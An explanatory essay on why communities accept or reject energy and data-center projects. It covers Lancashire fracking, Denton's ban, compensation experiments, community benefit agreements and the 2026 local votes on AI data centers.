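Many residents expected the government to overrule the council long before it did. *Fracking Lancashire* (Short and Szolucha, 2017) drew on interviews, public hearings and more than a year of fieldwork. One parish councilor felt that everybody knew they were "wasting our time because the government wants it". Others complained that Cuadrilla always had the last word at hearings, or that a planning officer had acted like a salesman for the industry. Another was angry that a 2011 law had promised communities more power and ministers had then taken it back when they disliked the result.

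Short had been an expert witness at the planning hearings, and many of the interviewees were campaigners. The interviews are good evidence of what opponents resented, but not of how many residents felt the same way.

*Humanizing hydrocarbon frontiers* (2020) covers a slightly wider range of opinion. Its researchers interviewed 31 people in 2019, of whom 22 opposed shale gas, six supported it and three were ambivalent. Taking part in the planning process had been very hard on some of them. One opponent's group had to get 30 large binders of documents to the planning inspectorate in Bristol, about 200 miles away. Another had fallen out with his wife and daughter over the time he spent on the inquiry, which he called "horrendous".

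A supporter of fracking used the same word. Opponents pushed and shoved her after she gave evidence on behalf of business. Her side won at Preston New Road, so her distress can't have come from being overruled. Some of the harm came from the inquiry itself, which set neighbors against each other and left volunteers trying to match a company's lawyers.

The minister's decision added to the anger. A woman living near the site called it "disgusting", said it had changed her whole outlook, and asked what the point of everyone's time and effort had been. This looks like the frustration effect. But she also said that nothing could make her feel safe about fracking and that she didn't want it in the area, so she would probably have rejected the wells however the government had approved them. Being overruled seems to have changed her opinion of the government more than of the wells.

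In Warwick Business School's *It's about a lot more than drilling for gas*, Michael Bradshaw blamed the opposition partly on poor communication, arguing that Cuadrilla had failed to engage the community and that the government had failed to explain why shale gas was in the national interest. One resident's story supports his criticism of Cuadrilla. According to Short and Szolucha, two men asked to test the water in the resident's well but refused to share the results with anyone who was not a customer of Cuadrilla. They relented only after 20 minutes of heated conversation with their boss. Better engagement might have won over some undecided residents, but it is unlikely to have persuaded the woman who wanted no fracking at all.

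Not every critic wanted more participation. In *'We Want Experts'*, Hawkins argues that the public sees expertise as a foundation of legitimate decisions about fracking, rather than an obstacle to them. If so, an independent inspector would be more valuable than another public meeting. But expertise only helps if people trust the experts, and opponents in Lancashire thought their own expert witnesses had been treated with contempt by officials.

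### Fear of earthquakes

A simpler explanation for the opposition is that people feared what fracking would do to them. The government's record fits this explanation well. It stopped fracking in 2019 because of the tremors at Preston New Road, not because it changed its mind about the council's refusal. But an election was a few weeks away, so public opinion may have influenced the timing.

Residents also had reasons to worry before the minister overruled anyone. They remembered the tremors of 2011, and one asked how they could trust a company that had "messed up their only frack job to date". The five main technical objections that Short and Szolucha list all concern the outcome rather than the procedure: truck traffic, industrialization of the countryside, water pollution, air pollution, and noise and earthquakes.

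National surveys partly support this. *Humanizing hydrocarbon frontiers* notes that successive government surveys recorded falling support for shale gas and rising opposition from 2014 onward. The decline began two years before the minister's approval and four years before fracking began at Preston New Road, so neither the approval nor the later tremors can have started it, although both may have sped it up. The surveys covered the whole country, so they mostly recorded the opinions of people who had not been consulted about a well.

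Residents' fear of fracking is hard to separate completely from their objections to the procedure. Planning law restricts which objections count, and Short and Szolucha say that it kept health and social effects from being weighed in the decision. Szolucha later found that excluding concerns in this way made residents more resentful, and that this resentment made them more worried about the risks. One resident interviewed in 2019 linked the process to her doubts about fracking, noting that the government had overridden the council and that Cuadrilla was lobbying for looser limits on tremors. She asked why anyone would need to "move the goalposts" if fracking was as good as the company claimed.

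Perceived risk probably explains most of the objections to the wells, while the government's handling of them explains more of the distrust. The interviews don't show how much each factor contributed to an individual resident's anger.

### A promise of local consent

In September 2022, with gas prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Prime Minister Liz Truss announced that her government would lift the moratorium. The government argued that it was right to pursue "all means" of increasing British oil and gas production, Keating reported in *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*. But Truss promised that fracking would go ahead only where local people consented.

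This would have given communities the veto that Lancashire had lacked. But the government never settled how to measure consent or who counted as local. One objector in Lancashire came from a parish of 500 people, in a county of more than a million. Votes in the parish and the county could easily have produced opposite results. Truss resigned in October, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days, so no community used the promised veto.

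The moratorium in England still applies, but only to fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic meters of fluid per stage or 10,000 in total (Drill or Drop, *Ban must “shut the door” on all forms of fracking*, 2026). Companies want to use smaller volumes at three sites. In September 2026 the energy minister Martin McCluskey refused to ban lower-volume fracking, saying there was no clear evidence that it caused tremors people could feel (Hayhurst, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, 2026). Earlier in the debate Alison Hume, whose constituency includes one of the sites, had argued that residents would face the same noise, lights and trucks whatever the volume.

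The government introduced its Energy Independence Bill on November 4, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), and the House of Commons began debating it in December. Holder (2026) reports in *Energy Independence Bill* that it aims to block fracking permanently. The minister Lord Whitehead had explained in a written answer, *Fracking* (2026), that the bill would do this by ending new exploration licenses, while the moratorium would continue to cover existing ones. The limits on shale fracking depend on licenses and volumes of fluid rather than on whether local residents want it.

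### Denton's ban

Denton is a city of about 123,000 people near Dallas, and some of its wells stood a couple of hundred feet from homes. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had set no minimum distance between wells and homes, and many cities had therefore set their own (DeSmog, *No Action Taken on a Proposal to Repeal Denton, Texas Fracking Ban*, 2015).

According to Green Source Texas' *Denton activists regrouping after city's historic fracking ban nullified*, residents sought a ban only after learning that energy companies had already registered about a fifth of the city's land for drilling. Operators said the registrations entitled them to follow the 2004 rules rather than the city's newer ones. Residents then collected signatures for a vote to ban fracking. This is the campaigners' account, but it suggests that enforceable rules on distance might have satisfied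 some people who ended up voting for a ban.

On November 4, 2014, nearly 59% of Denton voters supported the fracking ban, according to The Texas Tribune. Within hours, the Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's land office each sued. They argued that only state agencies could regulate the industry, Courthouse News reported. The industry also argued that the ban violated property rights by leaving no way to profit from the gas. In May 2015, the governor signed House Bill 40, which took most power over oil and gas drilling away from cities and made the ban unenforceable.

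The city council repealed the ban that June, calling the move a "strategic repeal" that would undercut the lawsuits (CBS News, *Denton Leaders Repeal Voter-Approved Fracking Ban*). Many council members said they had no choice (KERA, *Denton Repeals City Ban on Fracking*, 2015). Even some people who had campaigned for the ban wanted it repealed (KUT, *Why Advocates Who Helped Pass Denton's Fracking Ban Now Want to See*, 2015). One councilman, Kevin Roden, still thought drilling didn't belong in neighborhoods, but he was willing to repeal the ban if that made House Bill 40 easier to overturn.

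Drillers soon went back to work. The council had dropped the ban because it expected to lose in court against the state law that overruled it, though the official record alone would suggest that the city had changed its mind. Opposition continued, and campaigners turned to fighting that law across the state.

### Would it have been better not to ask?

People sometimes conclude that consulting a community and then overruling it is worse than never consulting it. Testing this requires knowing what would have happened without the consultation.

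Suppose 30% of residents are willing to accept a fracking site when they first hear of it. The council consults them and refuses the site, a minister approves it anyway, and acceptance falls to 15%. In a similar town, the minister approves a site without anyone consulting residents. If acceptance there falls only to 25%, consulting people and then overruling them lowered acceptance by 10 points more than not consulting them. If it falls to 10%, the residents who were consulted reacted less badly, even though they were overruled.

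Nobody has these figures for Lancashire or Denton. The two cases show the order of events and the reasons residents gave, but they have no comparison group of people who had no say. Such a group might have appeared in England. In 2018 the government consulted on letting companies explore for shale gas without local planning permission and on moving approval of production wells to the national level (Evensen, 2018), but it dropped the plans the following year.

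A survey of residents near Roseacre Wood and Preston New Road could have been a better test. Both groups faced the same company, took their objections to the same council and went through the same inquiry, but only one group lost. If the losers had become much more distrustful than the winners, that would be some evidence that overruling people damages trust. It would still not show whether giving residents no say would have been better, and the winners might have trusted the process simply because they got what they wanted.

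Folger's account of resentment gives a reason to suspect that being overruled hurts more than being ignored. The residents of Preston New Road had won a better result and kept it for more than 15 months, so they did not have to imagine one. But their councilors had listened and agreed with them. Some residents may have come away thinking better of the county and worse of the national government, and a single question about trust in "the authorities" would miss both changes.

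### Local vetoes

Governments have a serious argument for overruling a community. A gas field can supply homes across a country, while its trucks pass through a few villages. If every possible host can refuse, a project that does more good than harm may never find a site. None of the 41 French communes would approve the study area for a power line. National voters also have a claim to be heard, and a county council doesn't represent them. Energy Voice reported that business groups welcomed the approval of Preston New Road as a step toward new domestic gas supplies.

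The argument depends on the national benefit, which was uncertain in Lancashire. The wells were exploratory, and Cuadrilla never produced gas from them commercially. The minister who judged the national interest belonged to a government that had already declared its support for shale, so opponents had reason to doubt that he was neutral. Texas changed the law after Denton's vote, although the state maintained that cities had never had the power to ban fracking. A higher authority can reasonably make the final decision on such projects, but people have more reason to accept that decision if the authority sets the limits of local power before they vote.

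In *‘Going through the dance steps’*, Williams, Martin and Stirling (2023) examined what people could raise and influence in four kinds of public participation on shale gas, including planning and environmental permits. In a policy brief, Williams (2022) recommends telling people which issues a process covers and what role they can realistically expect to have. This is sensible, but it may not prevent much frustration. Many opponents in Lancashire already expected the government to overrule the council, but still raised money for lawyers and spent years fighting.

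## Compensation and community benefit agreements

Opponents who cannot stop a project can often delay it by suing over its permits or lobbying the officials who grant them. Delay costs the developer money, which gives opponents something to bargain with. A *community benefit agreement* is a contract in which the developer promises a coalition of local groups payments, jobs or protections, and the groups promise to support the project or at least not to oppose it. Most early agreements concerned redevelopment in American cities, but communities now negotiate them over data centers too.

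### Staples Center

In May 2000 the owners of the Staples Center, a sports arena in downtown Los Angeles, announced plans to surround it with hotels, shops, theaters and apartments. Some of the city's poorest neighborhoods lay next to the site. *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?* (Marantz 2015) describes the coalition that formed in response, which at its largest had 29 organizations, including two labor unions, and about 300 nearby residents. According to Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms*, the coalition reached a deal with the developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), in May 2001 after nine months of negotiation. Many scholars regard this as the first community benefit agreement in the United States.

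The contract's *Community Benefits Program* (2001) lists what AEG promised. The main items were these:

| Subject | Promise | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Parks | At least $1 million, spent according to a study of local needs | Yes |
| Housing | Affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes built | Yes |
| Parking | Up to $25,000 a year for five years toward permits for residents | Yes, if the city agreed to a permit zone |
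| Business tenants | Notify the coalition before signing leases, and meet it on request | Yes |
| Wages | 70% of jobs to pay a living wage | No |
| Hiring | Half of openings to go to low-income residents and other targeted applicants | No |

In return, coalition members agreed to speak for the project at public hearings. They also gave up certain legal claims, including some under California's environmental law, which lets groups sue when a government has not properly studied a project's effects. The threat of such lawsuits had been one of their main sources of leverage.

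The coalition could take AEG to court without waiting for the city to act, a power it wanted because the city was bad at enforcing its own rules. A 1998 evaluation had called the city's approach to its living-wage law "remarkably passive". The city also wrote the agreement into its own contract with AEG, and the terms applied to anyone who later bought part of the site.

Three months after signing, AEG won the city council's approval with the coalition's support. AEG had paid for that support, so it does not necessarily show acceptance. A community leader who testifies because her organization has signed a contract may still dislike the project, and her testimony is not evidence of what her neighbors think. The absence of a lawsuit also means little when the people most likely to sue have agreed not to.

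### What the agreement delivered

If agreements raise acceptance by improving projects, they have to produce real improvements. Marantz found that AEG and the later developers had technically kept many of their promises, but it was hard to tell how much the agreement had added.

AEG was supposed to report on wages every year but filed no report until 2014. That report showed the project had reached the 70% goal by 2013. But the city's living-wage law probably covered many of the employers anyway, and the contract counted any job under a union agreement as a living-wage job, whatever it paid. Marantz could not obtain the hiring reports.

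The contract required the developers to "develop or cause to be developed" affordable homes, but it did not define "cause to be developed". In 2005 the city capped the developers' contribution at $40,000 per home, which coalition members considered too little. Marantz estimates that the developers paid about 10% of the construction cost of the homes they helped to fund. Of the 377 homes that could count toward the requirement, 200 were dormitory units for young people in job training, although the contract gave priority to families. A lawyer for the coalition objected, but the coalition dropped the matter in exchange for contributions to a community land trust.

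A nearby apartment building with no community benefits agreement reserved 20% of its homes for tenants with very low incomes, a stricter standard than AEG's. But it had no three- or four-bedroom homes, so AEG's agreement may have helped larger families in particular. AEG also paid the $1 million for parks, though it could ask the city to deduct the money from fees it would have owed anyway.

The coalition's influence was uneven even under a binding contract. AEG consulted it about prospective business tenants, as promised, but an AEG executive told Marantz that the consultation had not affected which tenants the company chose.

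### Other ways to pay

Most compensation for living near a project involves less bargaining than this.

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | What residents give in return | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community benefit agreement | Developer and coalition | Support, or a promise not to oppose | The coalition, in court |
| Voluntary benefit fund | Mostly the developer | Nothing formal | Usually nobody, unless the developer signs a contract |
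| Payment to individuals | Developer or government | Sometimes the use of land, often nothing | The recipient, if a contract or law grants the payment |
| Shared ownership | The project's owners | Their own money or labor, at some risk | The owners |

British wind developers usually set up a voluntary fund. In 2013 members of the industry's trade association committed to paying at least £5,000 per megawatt of capacity. An organization accountable to the local community typically manages the money, so residents may have some say over how to spend the fund, but little over its size and none over the wind farm.

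### The Swiss survey

The best-known evidence that payment can reduce acceptance comes from the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. They asked 305 Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the question included compensation, 24.6% did. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about their 1997 paper, adds that the size of the offer, which went up to $8,700 per person, made no difference.

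One explanation is what economists call *motivation crowding-out*. People who would have hosted the waste out of a sense of duty may stop seeing it as a duty once they are offered money. They may also take the payment as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they had thought, or resent it as a bribe.

The survey provides little evidence on which explanation is right. If payment signals danger, larger offers should frighten people more, but the offers are also worth more, so the two effects could cancel out. The same people also answered both questions, and someone who had just agreed out of civic duty may not have wanted the interviewer to think she could be bought.

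Payment is a procedure as well as an outcome, because a price decides who gets the waste. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997) note in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* that the public does not always accept markets or lotteries as ways of making such decisions. So some people who turned down the money may have been objecting to how the authorities proposed to choose a site.

Newer evidence on nuclear waste is more favorable to payment. In a randomized experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives could help overcome local resistance to a repository.

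### Payments for German power lines

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked 6,568 German households how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on an overhead line in their neighborhood. They randomly assigned each household to one version of the question, which avoided the problem of asking people twice. Some households were not told of any payment. Others were told that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 per household each year, which by law it would have to spend on nature and the landscape. The rest were told that they would receive one of these amounts themselves.

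They used a model adapted from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, in which a resident chooses how strongly to support the line (*s*) so as to maximize

p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

Here *p* is the chance that the line gets built, *b* is its benefit to the resident, *e* is the harm it does her, and *r* is the payment. Her satisfaction from doing her part is *m*, and the burden of taking part is *c*. If *m* did not depend on *r*, a larger payment would always increase support. Crowding-out means *m* shrinks when someone offers her money.

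An example that leaves out *p* and *c* shows how this could work. Suppose a line would bring Jonas €50 of benefit and €300 of harm, but he values contributing to clean energy at €300. He comes out €50 ahead and votes yes. An offer of €100 makes the vote feel like a sale, so he loses the €300 of satisfaction and ends up €150 behind. An offer of €500 would put him ahead again.

Without any payment, 66.8% of the households voted for the line. The other groups voted as follows:

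| Yearly amount per household | Paid to the community | Paid to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Only the two smaller household payments made a statistically significant difference, lowering the yes vote by about five points, far less than the 26 points in the first Swiss survey. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded city residents, who are unlikely to get a new line near their homes. The version published in 2020, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?*, concludes more cautiously that personal payments "may have a negative effect". The firmer result is that none of the payments clearly increased acceptance.

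People who had voted no after hearing an offer chose their reasons from a list. More than half said they cared more about an untouched landscape than about money, 37% took the payment as a bad sign, and only 10% thought it was too low. The share who saw a bad sign was about the same for household and community payments. Fear of hidden harm therefore can't easily explain why household payments did worse, which makes crowding-out a more plausible explanation.

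These results may not apply outside Germany. Simora and colleagues cite a study of the European Union in which payments to communities slightly increased acceptance in most countries but reduced it in Germany.

### Benefits or bribes

In Britain, critics have often described payments from wind developers as bribes, and newspapers have reported similar complaints about money offered near fracking sites. Walker, Wiersma and Bailey tested the effect of this criticism in 2014 with 311 people in Exmouth, on the English coast. One group read only about a possible offshore wind farm, a second also read about the benefits the community would probably receive, and a third read all of this and that some people considered such benefits a bribe. Support was higher among people who had read about the benefits, but not among those who had also read about bribery.

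*Community benefits or community bribes?* (Walker, Russel and Kurz, 2017) looked for a way around this problem in a follow-up experiment with 229 people in nearby Torbay. Everyone who read about community benefits also read the accusation of bribery. Some read that developers offered the benefits voluntarily, and others that government policy required them.

Average support was about 4.9 when policy required the benefits and 4.3 when they were voluntary, compared with 4.15 among people who read nothing about benefits. Requiring the benefits made a significant difference, but offering them voluntarily did no better than not mentioning them. Support was lowest, at 4.0, when a developer offered benefits voluntarily and denied that they were bribes, although this drop could have been due to chance.

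The requirement seemed to work by making people expect to gain more from the wind farm, not by making the payments look less like bribes. Perhaps people doubted that a company would keep a voluntary promise. If so, residents may care as much about whether a community benefit agreement can be enforced as about how much it pays. But only 13% of the households that received the survey replied, leaving about 30 people in each group, and the researchers measured support rather than acceptance.

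### A discount for living near pylons

The UK government is about to try required payments on a large scale. Households within 500 meters of certain new or upgraded transmission lines will get up to £250 a year off their electricity bills for up to ten years. Ofgem, the energy regulator that will run the scheme, expects the first payments in early 2027. Communities may also receive lump sums of £200,000 per kilometer of overhead line, according to the government's *Scheme design for bill discounts for transmission network infrastructure*.

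Ofgem (2026) notes in a consultation on running the discount scheme that earlier research found bill discounts were among the measures people favored most. But people can like a discount without becoming more willing to live beside pylons. Davies (2026) reports in *£250 a year does not compensate rural communities living with pylons* that a Welsh countryside charity has already criticized the offer.

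No payments have been made yet, so there are no results to evaluate. The German experiment suggests that a sum of this size would gain little support, while the Torbay experiment gives more reason for hope because the payment is required by law rather than left to a developer's goodwill. Researchers could test the effect by comparing residents on either side of the 500-meter limit. Homes 490 and 510 meters from a line have nearly the same view, but only the closer ones get the discount. If both groups were equally opposed, the discount would have done little. A difference would be harder to interpret, because people just outside the limit might resent missing out.

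### A payment and a say

Residents had no part in setting the payments in any of these experiments. A community benefit agreement combines money with a say in what the money is for, and the two could work differently together. The following figures are invented to show what a researcher would need to compare:

| Share who accept the project | No say | A say |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 40% | 45% |
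| Payment | 50% | 65% |

If we compared only towns that have an agreement and towns that have nothing, we would see a 25-point gain in acceptance. Payment alone accounts for 10 of those points and a say alone for 5. The other 10 appear only when residents negotiate the payment themselves, perhaps because they ask for what they need or no longer see the money as a bribe.

Parkins and colleagues' experiment with Canadian landowners comes close to this design because it varied community involvement separately from ownership and payments. But the landowners only read that a developer would involve the community, which is different from taking part in a negotiation.

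The effects of income and control are harder to separate in studies of shared ownership. According to Macdonald, Glass and Creamer (2017), Scottish communities have objected to commercial wind farms because they had no power over the size and location of the turbines and saw no material benefit. Community ownership addresses both complaints. Macdonald and colleagues cite research in which it increased acceptance of particular wind farms, but the increase could come from the income, the control or both. Communities that start their own wind farms also probably liked wind power to begin with, and some of these projects have still met strong local opposition. In Nova Scotia, ownership had no significant effect of its own.

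Paying people may also be justified even if it does not increase acceptance. *Acceptance, acceptability and environmental justice*, a paper on wind farm benefits, questions the usual assumption that the purpose of these benefits is to speed up planning consent. A household that has to look at pylons so that a distant city can have electricity may be owed something even if it still opposes them.

### Who negotiates for everyone

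The Staples Center coalition was unusually good at including residents, but its members wanted different things. The hotel workers' union was wary of tactics that might delay a project likely to create many union jobs, which weakened the threat of a lawsuit. Some members wanted to redesign the whole district to fit the neighborhood, but that did not happen. Most of the environmental measures the coalition had proposed were also dropped. Sandra McNeill, one of the coalition's leaders, told Marantz of tensions between what residents wanted and what some labor organizations considered important and achievable.

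Other agreements have drawn harsher criticism, including claims that the groups who signed did not represent the surrounding community. A developer has reason to prefer agreeable partners, and an ordinary contract does not require those groups to win a vote of the people they speak for.

Elected officials have a better claim to speak for everyone, but they may value a payment differently from the people nearest the project. In the German town of Hünfelden, the mayor argued that a wind farm would save the local swimming pool and said that the money had helped win people over. The whole town can use the pool, but only some residents live near the turbines. Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool* reports that researchers who studied Hünfelden and nine other cases found that many people remained critical of turbines near their homes despite payments to their towns.

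People who want no project at all have little reason to join a coalition that bargains mainly by offering its support, and they give up nothing when the coalition signs an agreement. A developer can therefore have a contract with 29 organizations and still be sued by the neighbors most determined to stop the project.

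## AI data centers and the communities asked to host them

The coalition near the Staples Center had nine months to bargain with the developer, but people who live near a planned data center often learn of it only after local officials have begun talking to its developer, sometimes under a promise of secrecy.

### Before the first hearing

A developer usually starts by securing land, often with an *option*, the right to buy a site later at an agreed price. The option lets it give up the site at little cost if it fails to get permission to build. Next it approaches local officials and may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Tech Policy Press cites an academic's count that 25 of the 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed one.

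Developers say the secrecy helps them avoid breaking insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. News that a large company plans to spend billions on a site could move share prices, which is a reason to hide the company's name but hardly the amount of water the building will use.

Zoning, the local rules about what owners may build where, mostly determines when residents first get a say. If the rules don't allow a data center on the site, the council has to change them, usually after a public hearing. If the rules already allow one, a few officials may be able to approve it without a hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's highest concentrations of data centers, but only in 2025 did it change its rules to require a hearing and a vote by its elected board, according to Stateline's *Data center growth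 drives locals to fight for more say* (2025).

Officials may make a commitment before residents get to speak, much as wind developers sign leases before hearings. KXXV's *'We don't want this'* describes how the council in Lacy Lakeview, Texas, voted 6–1 for a memorandum with a data center company before letting the public comment. Nearly a dozen neighbors then spoke against the project and one spoke for it. The memorandum wasn't binding, so the council could still change its mind.

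A community's early refusal doesn't always stand. Leaders of Saline Township, Michigan, voted in 2025 to block a data center that is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The developer sued, and the township settled for a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and other purposes (Hoplamazian, *Want an animal shelter?*, 2026). Pennsylvania municipalities can use zoning to steer data centers to particular places but can't refuse them outright (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

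### Ten agreements

Local governments that can't easily refuse a data center can still bargain over its terms. Few people knew what these governments had agreed to until the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, searched for the contracts in 2026. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* explains that officials often negotiate under confidentiality agreements, and that some contracts came to light only through public records requests. A contract can also give the public fewer chances to comment than an ordinance, which normally requires a comment period.

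By September, the Federation of American Scientists had ten agreements to compare. *Before Breaking Ground* describes all ten as executed, but St. Louis had not yet completed its final version, and the document from Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis of an agreement.

Local governments negotiated these deals, whereas residents' groups and unions negotiated the one for the Staples Center. The difference matters because a city can promise a developer its own cooperation, but it can't promise that residents won't object or sue.

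| Subject | Agreements that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Taxes | 9 |
| Transparency | 9 |
| Remedies for broken promises | 9 |
| Payments to the community | 8 |
| Jobs | 7 |
| Energy | 6 |
| Water | 6 |
| Noise | 5 |

Noise, water and electricity rates were the most consistent local concerns in the ordinances FAS reviewed, but the agreements cover money more often than noise or water. An agreement can also mention an issue and do little about it. The one in DeKalb, Illinois, is among the nine agreements counted as covering transparency, but it makes the building plans confidential and lets the developer redact documents before the city releases them.

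The payments look different next to the tax breaks that accompany some of them.

| Place | Payments to the community | Tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | None from the city |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | No tax on equipment for 5 years, then 75–95% off for 20 |
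| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None in the agreement |

FAS suggests that a community fund should receive at least as much as the government gives up in taxes. Cedar Rapids is giving up about 29 times the $18 million its fund will receive. This comparison assumes that the company would have come without the rebate, which may be wrong, and the city still expects to keep several hundred million dollars in property tax. But residents who hear only about the fund won't know that the tax rebate is far larger.

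Enforcement varies just as much. El Paso can reduce the developer's tax grants if it creates too few jobs. Pima County, Arizona, can't ask a court to make the developer keep its promises, and disputes over renewable energy can only go to non-binding mediation. FAS concludes that none of the agreements contains binding job requirements, but its summaries describe financial penalties for missing job targets in El Paso, St. Louis and Warrenton.

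### Lancaster

Lancaster's agreement is the only one of the ten labeled a community benefits agreement, and it is the best documented. The dispute began in February 2025, when the city's zoning officer classified two proposed data centers as "wholesale trade and storage", a use the existing rules allowed on both sites (Reber, 2025, *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations*). The first phase would fit within the footprint of an existing building, so it didn't need land development approval either.

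Frank Arcoleo, a member of the advocacy group Lancaster Stands Up, found out that summer and was furious that there had been no votes or hearings. He appealed the classification. Days before the hearing, the developers sued, arguing that nobody could appeal it. Keystone Newsroom (2025) reported that by December they had started building while the courts were still considering the case.

Meanwhile, the City of Lancaster negotiated a community benefits agreement with the lead developer, Chirisa Technology Parks. The terms below come from the city's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, and the weak points come from Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026).

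| Subject | Promise | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | No louder than existing background noise at nearby homes and parks | No decibel limit |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day per campus | No efficiency standard for the cooling system, a major user of electricity |
| Electricity | All from clean sources | The owners can buy renewable energy credits instead |
| Jobs | A plan with goals for local hiring | Only "good faith efforts" to meet them |
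| Money | Two funds of $10 million each, plus $250,000 for planning | No direct community representative on the committee for one of the funds |

Some of these promises are substantial. The previous user of the site consumed at least 100,000 gallons of water a day, five times the new limit for a campus. The city can also draw missed payments from a letter of credit and ask a court to shut the data centers down if the owners break other promises. The noise rule is weaker than it appears, because a campus as loud as the existing background would comply while raising the total noise level by about 3 decibels.

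Opponents may have helped the city get these terms. They turned out for an August 2025 meeting where the council voted unanimously to draft stricter zoning rules. A lawyer for the environmental group PennFuture said the new rules would apply to any project that had neither a zoning permit nor a land development application, which was true of both data centers at the time. A developer facing unknown rules has good reason to settle. At the same meeting, the council president said Chirisa was willing to include a water commitment in an agreement. If their pressure worked, the opponents' voice improved the project, but no published account of the negotiations confirms this.

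The data center benefits agreement did not persuade its opponents. Lancaster Stands Up said it received the text only two days before the city council voted in November 2025. The council approved the agreement over the objections of residents who wanted it delayed or rejected (LancasterOnline, *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement*, 2025). The local chamber of commerce and three other organizations had supported it in a letter, saying they had "heard the community" and talked directly with Chirisa (Lancaster Chamber, 2025).

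In July 2026 Lancaster's council passed its new zoning rules. Future data centers will need a public hearing and can go on only 16 parcels, according to a meeting summary by Govly (2026), but the rules exempt the two data centers in the agreement, which had prompted residents to ask for hearings.

None of this measures acceptance across the city. Opponents may have been overrepresented at the meetings, as they were at wind farm meetings, and many other residents may be content with the agreement or unaware of it.

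### Trust or empty promises

People who have to decide on community benefits agreements disagree about their value. *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean* (Howell, 2026) reports that in McLean County, Illinois, where a developer's agreement was under discussion in October 2026, some interviewees called the contracts a tool for building trust and others called them empty promises.

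Supporters argue that an agreement lets a community ask for what it needs and hold a company to what it promises. Brookings (2026) agrees, provided that companies and local institutions work openly with residents. But in *Powering Progress*, an analysis for the World Resources Institute, Walker (2026) finds that developers rushing to build often negotiate in private.

A different objection, from the AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements*, is that a few people can trade away a community's bargaining power without asking everyone else, which weakens local organizing. The institute prefers legislation, which covers every project. Legislation is harder to trade away, but it offers little to a town where a developer has already applied for a permit.

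Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute told Hoplamazian that there is mixed evidence on whether agreements with developers leave communities better off, especially in smaller towns. Developers usually have more resources than the communities they bargain with, and a company can go bankrupt or sell the site. The evidence on whether agreements make people more accepting of data centers is mostly anecdotal.

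Several of the anecdotes are about gifts, which some residents see as bribes. In Saline, the city next to the township that had tried to refuse the data center, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million to renovate a recreation center. Mayor Brian Marl still hears from residents who are trying to stop the data center and doesn't think the money was "game-changing" for local opinion. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a Google data center. Neither gift gave residents a say in the project. The companies in Saline also gave the money after they knew they could build, so we can't infer much from it about what the same amount might have achieved in an open negotiation.

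Ellendale, North Dakota, welcomed a data center without an agreement with its developer, Applied Digital. Mayor Don Flaherty did not negotiate formally with the company and admits that this may have been naive. He expects the town's tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million, and he thinks the benefits outweigh his worries. However, some rents have doubled and pushed families out, and those families might not agree with him.

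### The votes of November 3

In 2026 many communities voted on data centers instead of bargaining over them. Monterey Park, California, banned them in June with 86% of the vote, which FAS describes as the first such ban by voters in the country. On November 3, CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, while Rogelberg (2026) counted 45 in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. By either count, voters sided against data centers on all but one measure.

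Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives and that 77% of voters opposed data centers. An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 47 results for the year through November 13, of which 46 limited data centers and one favored them.

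Citizens generally have to collect signatures to get a measure on the ballot, and they do so where many people are already angry. A town that is happy with its data center has no reason to hold a vote, so these results don't mean that 98% of American towns would refuse one. The margins are still striking, because opponents can force a vote and then lose it, which almost never happened here.

Voters in these towns mostly used their power to refuse data centers, even though a binding vote gives residents far more influence than a hearing does. If influence made people more willing to host data centers, these towns should have been among the most willing. The refusals don't mean that voting failed, because a ballot records what people want and can reveal opposition that a poorly attended hearing would have missed. In the Swedish experiments, too, a direct vote did little to make people accept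 a result they disliked. A developer who proposes a referendum hoping to calm a town may only learn sooner that the town doesn't want the project.

Nobody seems to have measured whether places with agreements or early consultation voted differently. The November results offer little evidence about the ten agreements FAS collected, because only two, in Marysville, Ohio, and DeKalb, come from states that held votes that day. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents wanted a referendum to undo the council's approval of 2,614 acres for data centers, but the state's highest court blocked it. The county has since negotiated its agreement worth more than $110 million, but without the referendum there will be no ballot result to show whether the money changed residents' minds.

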